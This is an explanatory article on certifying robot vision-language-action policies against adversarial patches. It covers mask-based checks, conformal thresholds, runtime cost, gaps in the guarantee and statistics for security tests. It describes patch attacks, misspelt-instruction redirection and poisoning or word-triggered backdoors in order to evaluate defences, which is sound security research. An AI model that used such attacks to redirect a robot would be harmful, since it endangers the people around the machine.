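*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives such a proof for robot policies. The method needs no access to weights or internal values, so it could also protect a rented policy if the customer can run many extra queries.

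### Masks that must cover the patch

CertVLA takes its masks from a defence for image classifiers, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, developed. A mask is a square that overwrites part of the image with fixed values. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so the masks overlap in a grid and at least one of them must cover the whole patch. For masks of side $M$ whose starting points are $s$ pixels apart, this works for patches of side

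$$P\le M-s+1$$

To see why, take a single row of pixels. The first mask covers pixels 0 to $M-1$ and the second starts at pixel $s$. A patch that extends past the left edge of the second mask starts at pixel $s-1$ or earlier, so it ends at pixel $s+P-2$ or earlier. The first mask covers all of it if $s+P-2\le M-1$, which is the same condition.

On a row of six pixels, three-pixel masks starting at pixels 0, 2 and 3 are enough to cover every possible two-pixel patch. No single mask fully covers a three-pixel patch on pixels 1 to 3. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels and a patch of 50 × 50 pixels (5% of the image), an eight-by-eight grid of masks needs a stride of 22 pixels and masks of 71 × 71 pixels. Each of the 64 masks hides 10% of the image.

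### Checking each answer with a second mask

In that example, usually only one of the 64 masks covers the whole patch, and the defender cannot tell which. The policy's answers to the other 63 images may all follow the patch, so choosing the most common answer could select the attacker's action. CertVLA instead tests each answer with a second mask:

1. It queries the policy with mask $i$ on the image and treats the answer $A_i$ as a candidate.
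2. It keeps mask $i$ in place, adds each of the 64 masks in turn and queries the policy again, which gives 64 answers $A_{i,j}$.
3. It accepts $A_i$ if all 64 answers lie within a tolerance of it.
4. If one answer does not, it drops the candidate and moves on to the next first mask.

The proof uses only one of the 64 predictions that $A_i$ had to match, the one made with masks $i$ and $j^\star$, where $j^\star$ covers the patch. Mask $j^\star$ overwrites every pixel the attacker controls, so the attacked image with these two masks is identical to the clean image with the same masks. An accepted action therefore lies within the tolerance of the policy's prediction on a patch-free image, although the defender never learns which mask was $j^\star$.

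The robot executes $A_i$, the action the policy predicts from an image with only one mask. That image may still show the patch, but the patch cannot have changed the action by more than the tolerance.

### How far the answers may differ

Class labels can be compared for exact agreement, but a robot's actions are continuous numbers. Hiding a corner of the table might change a forward command from 0.31 to 0.32 without changing what the robot does, so CertVLA would reject almost everything if it required exact agreement.

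It measures the distance $d$ between two action chunks on a scale from 0 to 1, much like Wang and colleagues' normalised action discrepancy, averaged over all executed steps and dimensions. Some pairs of masks change the action more than others, since a mask over the gripper hides more useful information than one over an empty corner. Lu, Peng and colleagues therefore record the distances for each pair on clean rollouts, take the 95th percentile $Q_{i,j}$ and use it as that pair's unit:

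$$z_{i,j}=\frac{d(A_{i,j},A_i)}{Q_{i,j}+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A candidate passes if $z_{i,j}\le\tau$ for every second mask $j$.

A second set of clean rollouts determines the threshold $\tau$. Each rollout gets the score

$$S=\max_q\,\min_i\,\max_j\,z_{q,i,j}$$

which is the smallest threshold at which the whole rollout would have passed. Reading from the right, the formula finds the worst second mask for each candidate, then the best candidate at each query $q$, then the hardest query of the rollout. The owner chooses $\alpha$, the share of clean rollouts that may fail the check. With $n$ scores in ascending order, $\tau$ is the one at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. For 99 rollouts, an $\alpha$ of 0.05 selects the 95th score and an $\alpha$ of 0.5 selects the 50th.

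This procedure, called conformal prediction, ensures that a new clean rollout passes with probability at least $1-\alpha$, provided it comes from the same conditions as the calibration rollouts. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this guarantee holds on average over the data, so a robot could pass 90% of the time on one task and 10% on another and still meet a 50% target.

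Because $d$ is an average, a large error in one value may also have little effect on it. A chunk of eight actions with seven dimensions has 56 values, so reversing the gripper command on a single step adds at most 1/56, or 0.018, to the distance. With $Q_{i,j}=0.02$ and $\tau=1.5$, the tolerance is 0.03, and this reversal would pass. An owner whose robot carries glasses should separately require exact agreement on the gripper command.

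### From one query to a whole rollout

CertVLA certifies a rollout only if every query passes, because a single failure may let the attacker choose the next chunk. A patch can also cause a task to fail after the patch is gone. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed an EDPA patch from OpenVLA-OFT's view after it had affected about five chunks, or two seconds of movement. On LIBERO's Long suite, the policy then finished only 36.2% of rollouts, compared with 89.9% after random action errors of the same size.

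Long rollouts are hard to certify. If each query independently has a 99% chance of passing, all 50 queries in a rollout pass only 61% of the time. Xiang and colleagues suggest defending only some frames of a video to save time, but a robot would then execute unchecked action chunks between those frames.

If all queries pass, every executed chunk lies within the tolerance of a patch-free prediction for the state the robot has actually reached. This remains true if the patch moves between queries. The robot may still fail its task, because the patch-free prediction comes from an image with two masks, which may hide the bowl the robot is supposed to pick up, and because deviations within the tolerance can add up over a rollout.

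Lu, Peng and colleagues therefore prove task success only under the extra condition that every rollout whose actions stay this close to patch-free, doubly masked predictions completes the task. Tests can find counterexamples to this condition but cannot prove it. The most direct evidence would be the number of rollouts that pass every check and still fail the task. The main results don't show this number, because they count a rollout as certified only if it also succeeds.

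### What the certified rates mean

The table gives average success rates under attack over the four LIBERO suites. "Defended" counts every completed task, and "certified" counts only those in which all queries passed.

| Policy | Patch: defended / certified | Object texture: defended / certified |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, fine-tuned on masked images | 94% / 82.5% | 70.25% / 56.25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94% / 94% | 78% / 76.75% |
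| π0 | 83.5% / 61.75% | 84% / 62.5% |
| π0.5 | 90.75% / 76.5% | 94.5% / 88.5% |

Every successful OpenVLA-OFT rollout under patch attack was certified. For π0, about a quarter of the successes included at least one query that failed the check. This may be because π0 starts from random noise, which can make its outputs differ even when the masks hide nothing important.

Textures are hard for this defence to handle because a mask that removes the pattern also hides the object. With textured objects, OpenVLA-OFT completed only 40% of the Long rollouts.

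CertVLA's 94% is the share of rollouts that passed under the particular attacks in the test. Another patch could make the answers disagree more often and lower that share, although the guarantee would still hold for the rollouts that passed. The certified rates are therefore not lower bounds against all attackers. Xiang and colleagues do report such a bound for their best classifier, which is guaranteed to label 62.1% of ImageNet test images correctly against any patch covering 2% of the image. They obtain it by checking every pair of masks on clean, labelled images.

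An owner could get closer to a true bound by checking all 64 candidates on a clean image. If all pass, at least one will still pass with any patch within the size limit, because the first mask that covers the patch removes it from all 64 of that mask's comparisons. This holds only for the images checked, and an attacked robot may reach other states.

The certified rates also look surprisingly high for the threshold. The main results use $\alpha=0.5$, which allows up to half of clean rollouts to fail. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) quotes a bound which implies that, with 99 calibration rollouts and no tied scores, between 50% and 51% of new clean rollouts should pass. Yet 94% of OpenVLA-OFT's rollouts passed under attack, where one would expect more disagreement. Tied scores or a difference between calibration and test rollouts might explain this. The certified rate on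 clean rollouts would help identify the cause.

The simulation results also lack an undefended comparison. The defence probably helps OpenVLA-OFT a lot, since the transferred patches of Lu, Yu and colleagues severely reduced its success rate. Under the same patches, an undefended π0 still had a success rate of 83.5% or 86%. If the CertVLA tests used patches of similar strength, π0's defended rate of 83.5% may show no gain.

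On a real arm running π0.5, Lu, Peng and colleagues did compare performance under attack with and without the defence. The robot succeeded in nine of ten trials without a patch, four of ten with the patch, and six of ten with both the patch and the defence. Three of those six successes were certified. The defence appeared to add two successes, which could easily be chance.

### The cost of 64 masks

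In the worst case, one decision takes about 4,160 policy calls: one without a mask, 64 with one mask and 4,096 with two. If the first candidate passes, 66 are enough. An owner can roughly halve the worst case, to 2,080 different masked images, by storing the policy's outputs, because the order of two masks makes no difference if both use the same fill colour. A flow-matching policy would also have to use the same starting noise each time.

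*VLA-HWBench* (2026) measured 250 ms per call for OpenVLA-OFT and 405 ms for π0.5 on a Jetson AGX Thor, a computer made for robots. Run one after another, 66 calls would take about 17 seconds with OpenVLA-OFT and 27 seconds with π0.5, and 4,160 calls would take about 17 and 28 minutes. OpenVLA-OFT's chunk of eight actions lasts only 0.4 seconds. Even at 30 ms per call on a faster machine, the best case of 66 calls would take about two seconds and the worst case of 4,160 calls about two minutes. Processing many masked images in parallel would shorten this but needs more hardware.

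LIBERO does not measure the effect of this delay because the simulation pauses while the policy computes. In *VLALagBench*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) moved the target objects at 0.1 m/s and found that a delay of only 100 ms reduced success on one task from 71.5% to 40.5%. Li and colleagues warn that the time taken by a safety check may cause the collision that the check is meant to prevent. For now, the method suits slow tasks in which nothing else moves.

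Using fewer masks requires fewer model calls, but each mask hides more of the image. For a 38-pixel patch, 25 masks with 75-pixel sides need at most 651 calls, whereas 64 masks can have 61-pixel sides. Lu, Peng and colleagues found that larger sets of smaller masks raised both success and certification rates, especially for OpenVLA-OFT.

For image classifiers, *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) avoids the second round of masks. It places the masks so that exactly $k$ of them cover any possible patch, and if the predictions disagree, it outputs a class that appears exactly $k$ times. The computation then grows with the number of masks instead of its square. Robot actions almost never repeat exactly, so this counting rule does not carry over directly.

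### When a query fails the check

If no candidate passes, CertVLA still executes the one with the smallest disagreement found so far. This ranking can be misleading because the program stops checking a candidate at its first failure, possibly after comparing it with only one other answer. The fallback helps explain why more rollouts succeed than receive a certificate, but it carries no guarantee.

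*ActFovea* (2026) describes a different run-time monitor. It can respond mildly, by slowing the robot down or executing fewer actions before the next query, or more strictly, by holding the robot's position and keeping the last gripper command. A slowed robot can still carry out the action the attacker chose. Holding is the better default where a wrong action could injure someone, provided the arm can stop safely where it is.

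The hold should begin at the first failed query. Wu and colleagues trained a policy to recover under attack and found that switching to it after five chunks instead of one reduced success on the Long suite from 47.4% to 20.5%. However, a robot that stands still may see the same image and fail the same check again. *ActFovea* sometimes adds one small backward movement before the hold, which could provide a new view. After several failures, the robot should call a person.

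As with safety filters, an attacker could use a stop rule to block the robot's work, in this case by keeping the answers from agreeing. Stopping at every failed query could also make the robot abandon half of its clean rollouts when $\alpha=0.5$. *OGAM* (2026), another run-time monitor, has a target of 5% false stops. CertVLA could use the same target, but this would loosen its tolerance, so a certified action could lie further from the patch-free prediction.

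### Attacks outside the guarantee

The limit applies to a patch's size in the image, so a sticker that appears 38 pixels wide from one distance appears 76 pixels wide from half that distance. This is a particular problem for a wrist camera, which moves close to objects. Several comparisons by Lu, Peng and colleagues limit patches to a width of 38 pixels, or 2.9% of the area of a 224 × 224 image, whereas Lu, Yu and colleagues use patches 50 pixels wide. Attackers also have a reason to use larger patches. In one transfer test by Lu, Yu and colleagues, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 79.75% with a patch covering 3% of the image to 20.75% with one covering 10%.

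Two small patches can defeat the defence because one mask may not cover both. Xiang and colleagues handle this for classifiers by using every combination of two masks, but their certified accuracy was 45.8% for two patches that each cover 1% of the image, compared with 63.2% for one patch that covers 2%. A similar problem arises when the same patch appears in different places in two cameras' images. With 64 mask positions per camera, covering every combination takes 4,096 joint masks and almost 17 million pairs of them.

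The guarantee does not cover an attacker who alters the whole camera image, or the laser and electromagnetic attacks in *Phantom Menace* if their effects spread beyond the permitted square. Masking also does not protect against a false instruction or joint reading. If an attacker changes "stove" to "plate", all the masked queries contain the same false instruction, so the answers may agree on the wrong task, and the robot would then carry it out with a valid certificate.

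The certificate covers a backdoor triggered by a single visible object within the size limit, because the proof makes no assumption about the policy's weights. It does not cover a backdoor triggered by a word. For a policy with memory, the masks would also have to cover the patch in every earlier image that the policy reads again.

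## Judging whether the test results show security

Suppose a robot completes 80% of its rollouts normally and 40% under attack. A study could report this as a 60% failure rate under attack, a drop in success of 40 percentage points, or a 50% relative drop in success. Published studies of robot policies have used all three measures as headline figures.

### What the percentage is a share of

Puthumanaillam and colleagues used misspelt instructions to redirect OpenVLA from the original task to the attacker's in 91.8% of the episodes in which it could do both when asked plainly. With plain instructions, it completed the original task in 76.5% of all episodes and the attacker's in 69.4%.

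The study does not report how many episodes qualified, but the two rates limit the number. If the two sets of episodes overlap as little as possible, 76.5 + 69.4 − 100 = 45.9% of episodes qualify. If they overlap as much as possible, 69.4% do. Multiplying by 91.8% gives a successful attack in 42–64% of all episodes, assuming one attacker's task per episode. On the Long suite, where OpenVLA often fails without any attack, the range is much wider, and the reported 86% could mean anything from 2% to 41% of all episodes. For π0.5, which rarely fails, the overall range is 84–89%.

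Both denominators are valid. The 91.8% shows how easily a few letters can redirect a policy that can do both tasks. An owner who wants to know how often this robot would do the attacker's task needs the lower range. The gap between the two figures narrows as policies improve, so a more capable policy can end up doing the attacker's task more often even if the reported rate stays the same.

Rollouts should not count if their outcome doesn't depend on what the policy does. *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price*, a 2026 study of low-cost simulated testing, found that five of its 200 scenes registered a success after about 0.3 seconds, before the policy had done anything meaningful, so a policy that did nothing would have scored 2.5%. The study excluded those scenes and checked every remaining success on video. An attack study should likewise look for scenes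 that register a failure whatever the robot does.

### A failed task or a chosen outcome

In the redirection study, OpenVLA failed the original task in 94.6% of qualifying episodes and completed the attacker's in 93.2%. Both happened in 91.8%, so OpenVLA failed the original task without completing the attacker's in only about 3%. Other attacks show a much larger gap between the two rates. With the GoBA backdoor at a 1% poisoning rate, for example, the robot nearly always failed its own task but seldom completed the attacker's, so the failure rate alone would greatly overstate the attacker's control.

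Testers should decide how to score borderline cases before testing starts. Puthumanaillam and colleagues, in their tests on a real arm, normally counted a dropped object or an operator's emergency stop as a failure of both tasks. That rule is cautious for a study claiming that an attack works, but too generous for one claiming that a robot is secure, because a robot that drops a glass has failed the attacker's task and so counts as having resisted the attack. A security test should count drops, collisions and emergency stops separately.

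### Whether there were enough trials

On a real arm, a patch left π0.5 with four successes in ten trials, and CertVLA's defence raised this to six. A Wilson interval shows how uncertain such a rate is. For $k$ successes in $n$ trials, with $p=k/n$ and $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence, its ends are

$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

*LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) tabulates every case for ten trials. Four successes give an interval of 17–69%, and six give 31–83%.

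Fisher's exact test, which *SHAPE* (2026) uses to compare the success counts of two robot policies, gives the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large. If the ten successes had fallen at random across the 20 trials, a split at least as uneven as four to six would occur 66% of the time (p = 0.66). Even the damage done by the patch is uncertain, since the robot succeeded nine times without it and four times with it (p = 0.057).

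To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 40% to 60%, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\times0.5\times0.5}+0.84\sqrt{0.4\times0.6+0.6\times0.4}\right)^2}{0.2^2}\approx97$$

rollouts in each condition, almost ten times as many as in the CertVLA test. The 1.96 sets the significance level, the 0.84 sets the chance of detection, and 0.5 is the average of the two rates. Smaller gains cost far more: *Physical AI* gives about 356 trials per policy for telling 60% from 70%.

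Running both conditions from the same starting scenes can reduce the number of trials needed, because only pairs with different outcomes count towards the comparison. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, gives 57 pairs as the number needed to detect a 20-point difference if outcomes differ in 30% of pairs. If the starting scene had no influence on the outcome, success rates of 40% and 60% would produce different outcomes in 52% of pairs, and the tester would need about 100 pairs.

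A tester may also stop early, but only with a method designed for it, because checking after every trial and stopping at the first favourable result produces too many false positives. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) presents a sequential test that corrects for this and needs up to 70% fewer trials than a fixed-size test.

Large simulated samples can be misleading too. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) runs each starting scene three times and keeps the repeats together when it calculates intervals, because they are not independent. Similarly, five hundred rollouts with one patch measure that patch's effect precisely, but patches made by the same method can differ widely, as Tae and Lee's tests on π0.5 suggest.

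Small differences between the scores of published policies are often inconclusive. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, could confirm only 19.8% of claimed LIBERO records as statistically significant from the published scores. The other claims may still be true, but an average score often contains too little information to tell. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, recommends at least 100 rollouts per task for conclusions about single tasks.

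Claims that a policy is secure often rest on tests in which an attack never succeeded. To show with 95% confidence that an attack succeeds in less than 1% of rollouts, a tester needs 299 rollouts without a success, since $0.99^{299}\approx0.05$. This calculation accounts only for the possibility that the chosen attack failed by chance, so more rollouts cannot rule out a stronger attack that nobody tried.

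### What would have happened without the attack

Ordinary changes to a scene can lower a policy's success rate as much as an attack can. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) measured how well policies perform under such changes to LIBERO scenes. Without the changes, OpenVLA succeeds in 76.5% of rollouts and OpenVLA-OFT in 97.1%.

| Ordinary change | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | Attack that needs this control |
|---|---|---|---|
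| Lighting | 8.1% | 88.7% | adversarial lighting |
| Background | 34.8% | 93.3% | patterns placed in the scene |
| Image noise | 15.2% | 75.8% | changes to the camera feed |
| Wording of the instruction | 23.0% | 79.5% | altered instructions |
| Robot's starting state | 3.5% | 31.9% | a backdoor triggered by posture |

If a study reported that adversarial lighting had cut OpenVLA's success to 8%, ordinary lighting changes could explain the whole drop. The same result on OpenVLA-OFT would be strong evidence that the attack caused it. The ordinary changes may be larger than the attacker's, so a study still needs a control the same size as the attack, such as the noise patch used by Wang and colleagues. Newer policies need controls too, since one model in *RoboSeed* (2026) scored 96.75% on LIBERO but 80.03% on the changed scenes.

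A claim of security needs a different control, which is to run the same attack on the undefended policy in the same scenes and confirm that it works. If the attack fails there too, the test cannot show that the defence did anything.

Checking that a policy follows its instruction is especially important on LIBERO. Jiang and colleagues built a small model that looks up each LIBERO task by number and cannot read text. It came within one percentage point of the best published result on three of the four suites. Larger policies may also ignore the text. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) found that policies with over 90% success kept producing the same outputs when their instructions were corrupted.

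### Whether the attacker knew the defence

A test is adaptive only if the attacker's whole search runs against the defended system. When Puthumanaillam and colleagues tested ways of cleaning up instructions, every stage of the search, from scoring candidates to the final rollout, queried the policy through the clean-up program. They applied the limits on editing to the text the attacker typed. If the program turned an innocent-looking instruction into the attacker's command, they counted that as a failure of the defence.

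Tests with old patches can overstate a policy's security. EDPA's defence gave OpenVLA some protection against EDPA's own patch but almost none against the later AGSD patch.

Test results also depend on the attacker's effort. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time after 10,000 search steps without the defence, and 20% after 100 steps with it, the shorter search might explain the whole improvement. Knowing the defence should never make an attacker weaker, because the attacker could still use an old patch. If an attack adapted to the defence does worse than an old patch, the tester should report the higher success rate and improve the search.

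A defence can also lower the attack success rate by preventing the robot from working. Suppose a device stops the robot at random in 60% of rollouts. An attack that succeeded 90% of the time would now succeed 36% of the time, but the robot's success rate without an attack would fall by the same proportion. Liu and colleagues therefore ask for success without an attack, false stops, delay and recovery to be reported alongside the attack success rate.

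### From test robots to robots in use

Liu and colleagues list 25 attack studies on VLA models. They classify nine as simulation-only, 13 as including a physical test, and three as neither. This undercounts the studies with physical tests, because *DropVLA*, *AttackVLA* and *Tex3D* also report trials on a real arm. At least 16 of the 25 therefore include some physical testing, though often very little. The redirection study used 15 trials per condition, and even 15 successes in 15 trials would give a Wilson interval with a lower bound of 80%.

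Most of the policies in these tests are open, and many are no longer new. The main results for EDPA's retraining, SARF, RECLAIM and the joint-state check all come from tests on OpenVLA, which was released in 2024. Researchers have good reasons to use open policies, since white-box attacks need the weights and other teams can repeat the tests.

Commercial robots may use private weights, more training data, additional sensors and separate safety controllers, any of which could make an attack harder. A more capable policy is not necessarily harder to attack, since the redirection attack worked more often on π0.5 than on OpenVLA. Results from open policies show which attacks a commercial supplier should test for, but not how often those attacks would succeed on its robots.

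The test results also don't show whether anyone has attacked a robot in service through its camera, instructions or other policy inputs. Nor do the 58 attack records that Liu and colleagues collected, because all of them are research studies. The Bluetooth takeover of Unitree's G1 was a researcher's demonstration, and it used a software flaw rather than the policy's inputs.

An incident database with no such cases would leave much uncertainty about how many attacks occur. If owners reported an average of three attacks a year, there would be a 5% chance of a year with no reports. If they recognised and reported only one attack in 50, that average would correspond to 150 attacks a year. Owners could plausibly overlook most attacks, since a robot that misses a cup because of an attacker's sticker looks much like one that misses it by accident. An empty database would be some evidence that spectacular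 attacks are rare, but it would not show that policies resist attacks. Attackers may have few such robots within reach, or easier ways to attack them than through the policy.

Owners can make attacks easier to recognise by storing the images, instruction, joint state, random seed and actions of each rollout. An investigator can then replay a query with the suspicious object covered. If this restores the normal action, and covering an equal area elsewhere does not, the object probably caused the error, though the test doesn't show whether somebody put it there on purpose.

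### A short form for reporting a security test

The field has no agreed format for reporting test results, and Li and colleagues list standardised evaluation as an open problem. The form below combines measures recommended by Liu and colleagues with rules on scoring and trial counts from *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*. It is filled in with an invented example of a robot that should put a bowl on the stove.

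| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| System tested | owner's fine-tuned π0.5, version 12, on a real arm; defence: joint-state check |
| What the attacker changes | one printed patch, at most 5% of the camera image |
| What the attacker knows | public base weights and the defence, but not the owner's weights |
| Attacker's effort | 20 patches made in simulation, ten attempts on the real arm, strongest patch kept |
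| Success criterion, fixed beforehand | bowl on the plate and not on the stove after the gripper lets go |
| Procedure | 100 matched starting scenes per condition, in random order; scorer sees only the final positions |
| Rollouts excluded | none |
| No patch, defence off | original task 90 of 100, attacker's task 0 |
| No patch, defence on | original task 88, attacker's task 0, false stops 2 |
| Noise patch, defence off | original task 84, attacker's task 1 |
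| Optimised patch, defence off | original task 35, attacker's task 41 (95% interval 32–51%) |
| Patch remade against the defence, defence on | original task 70, attacker's task 12 (95% interval 7–20%) |
| Harm in the last condition | three dropped bowls, one collision with the table |
| Added delay | 40 ms per prediction |
| Records kept | videos, inputs, random seeds and the result of every rollout |
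| Not tested | stolen weights, altered instructions, false joint readings, patterned bowls |
| Supported conclusion | the defence makes this attack less successful but does not stop it |
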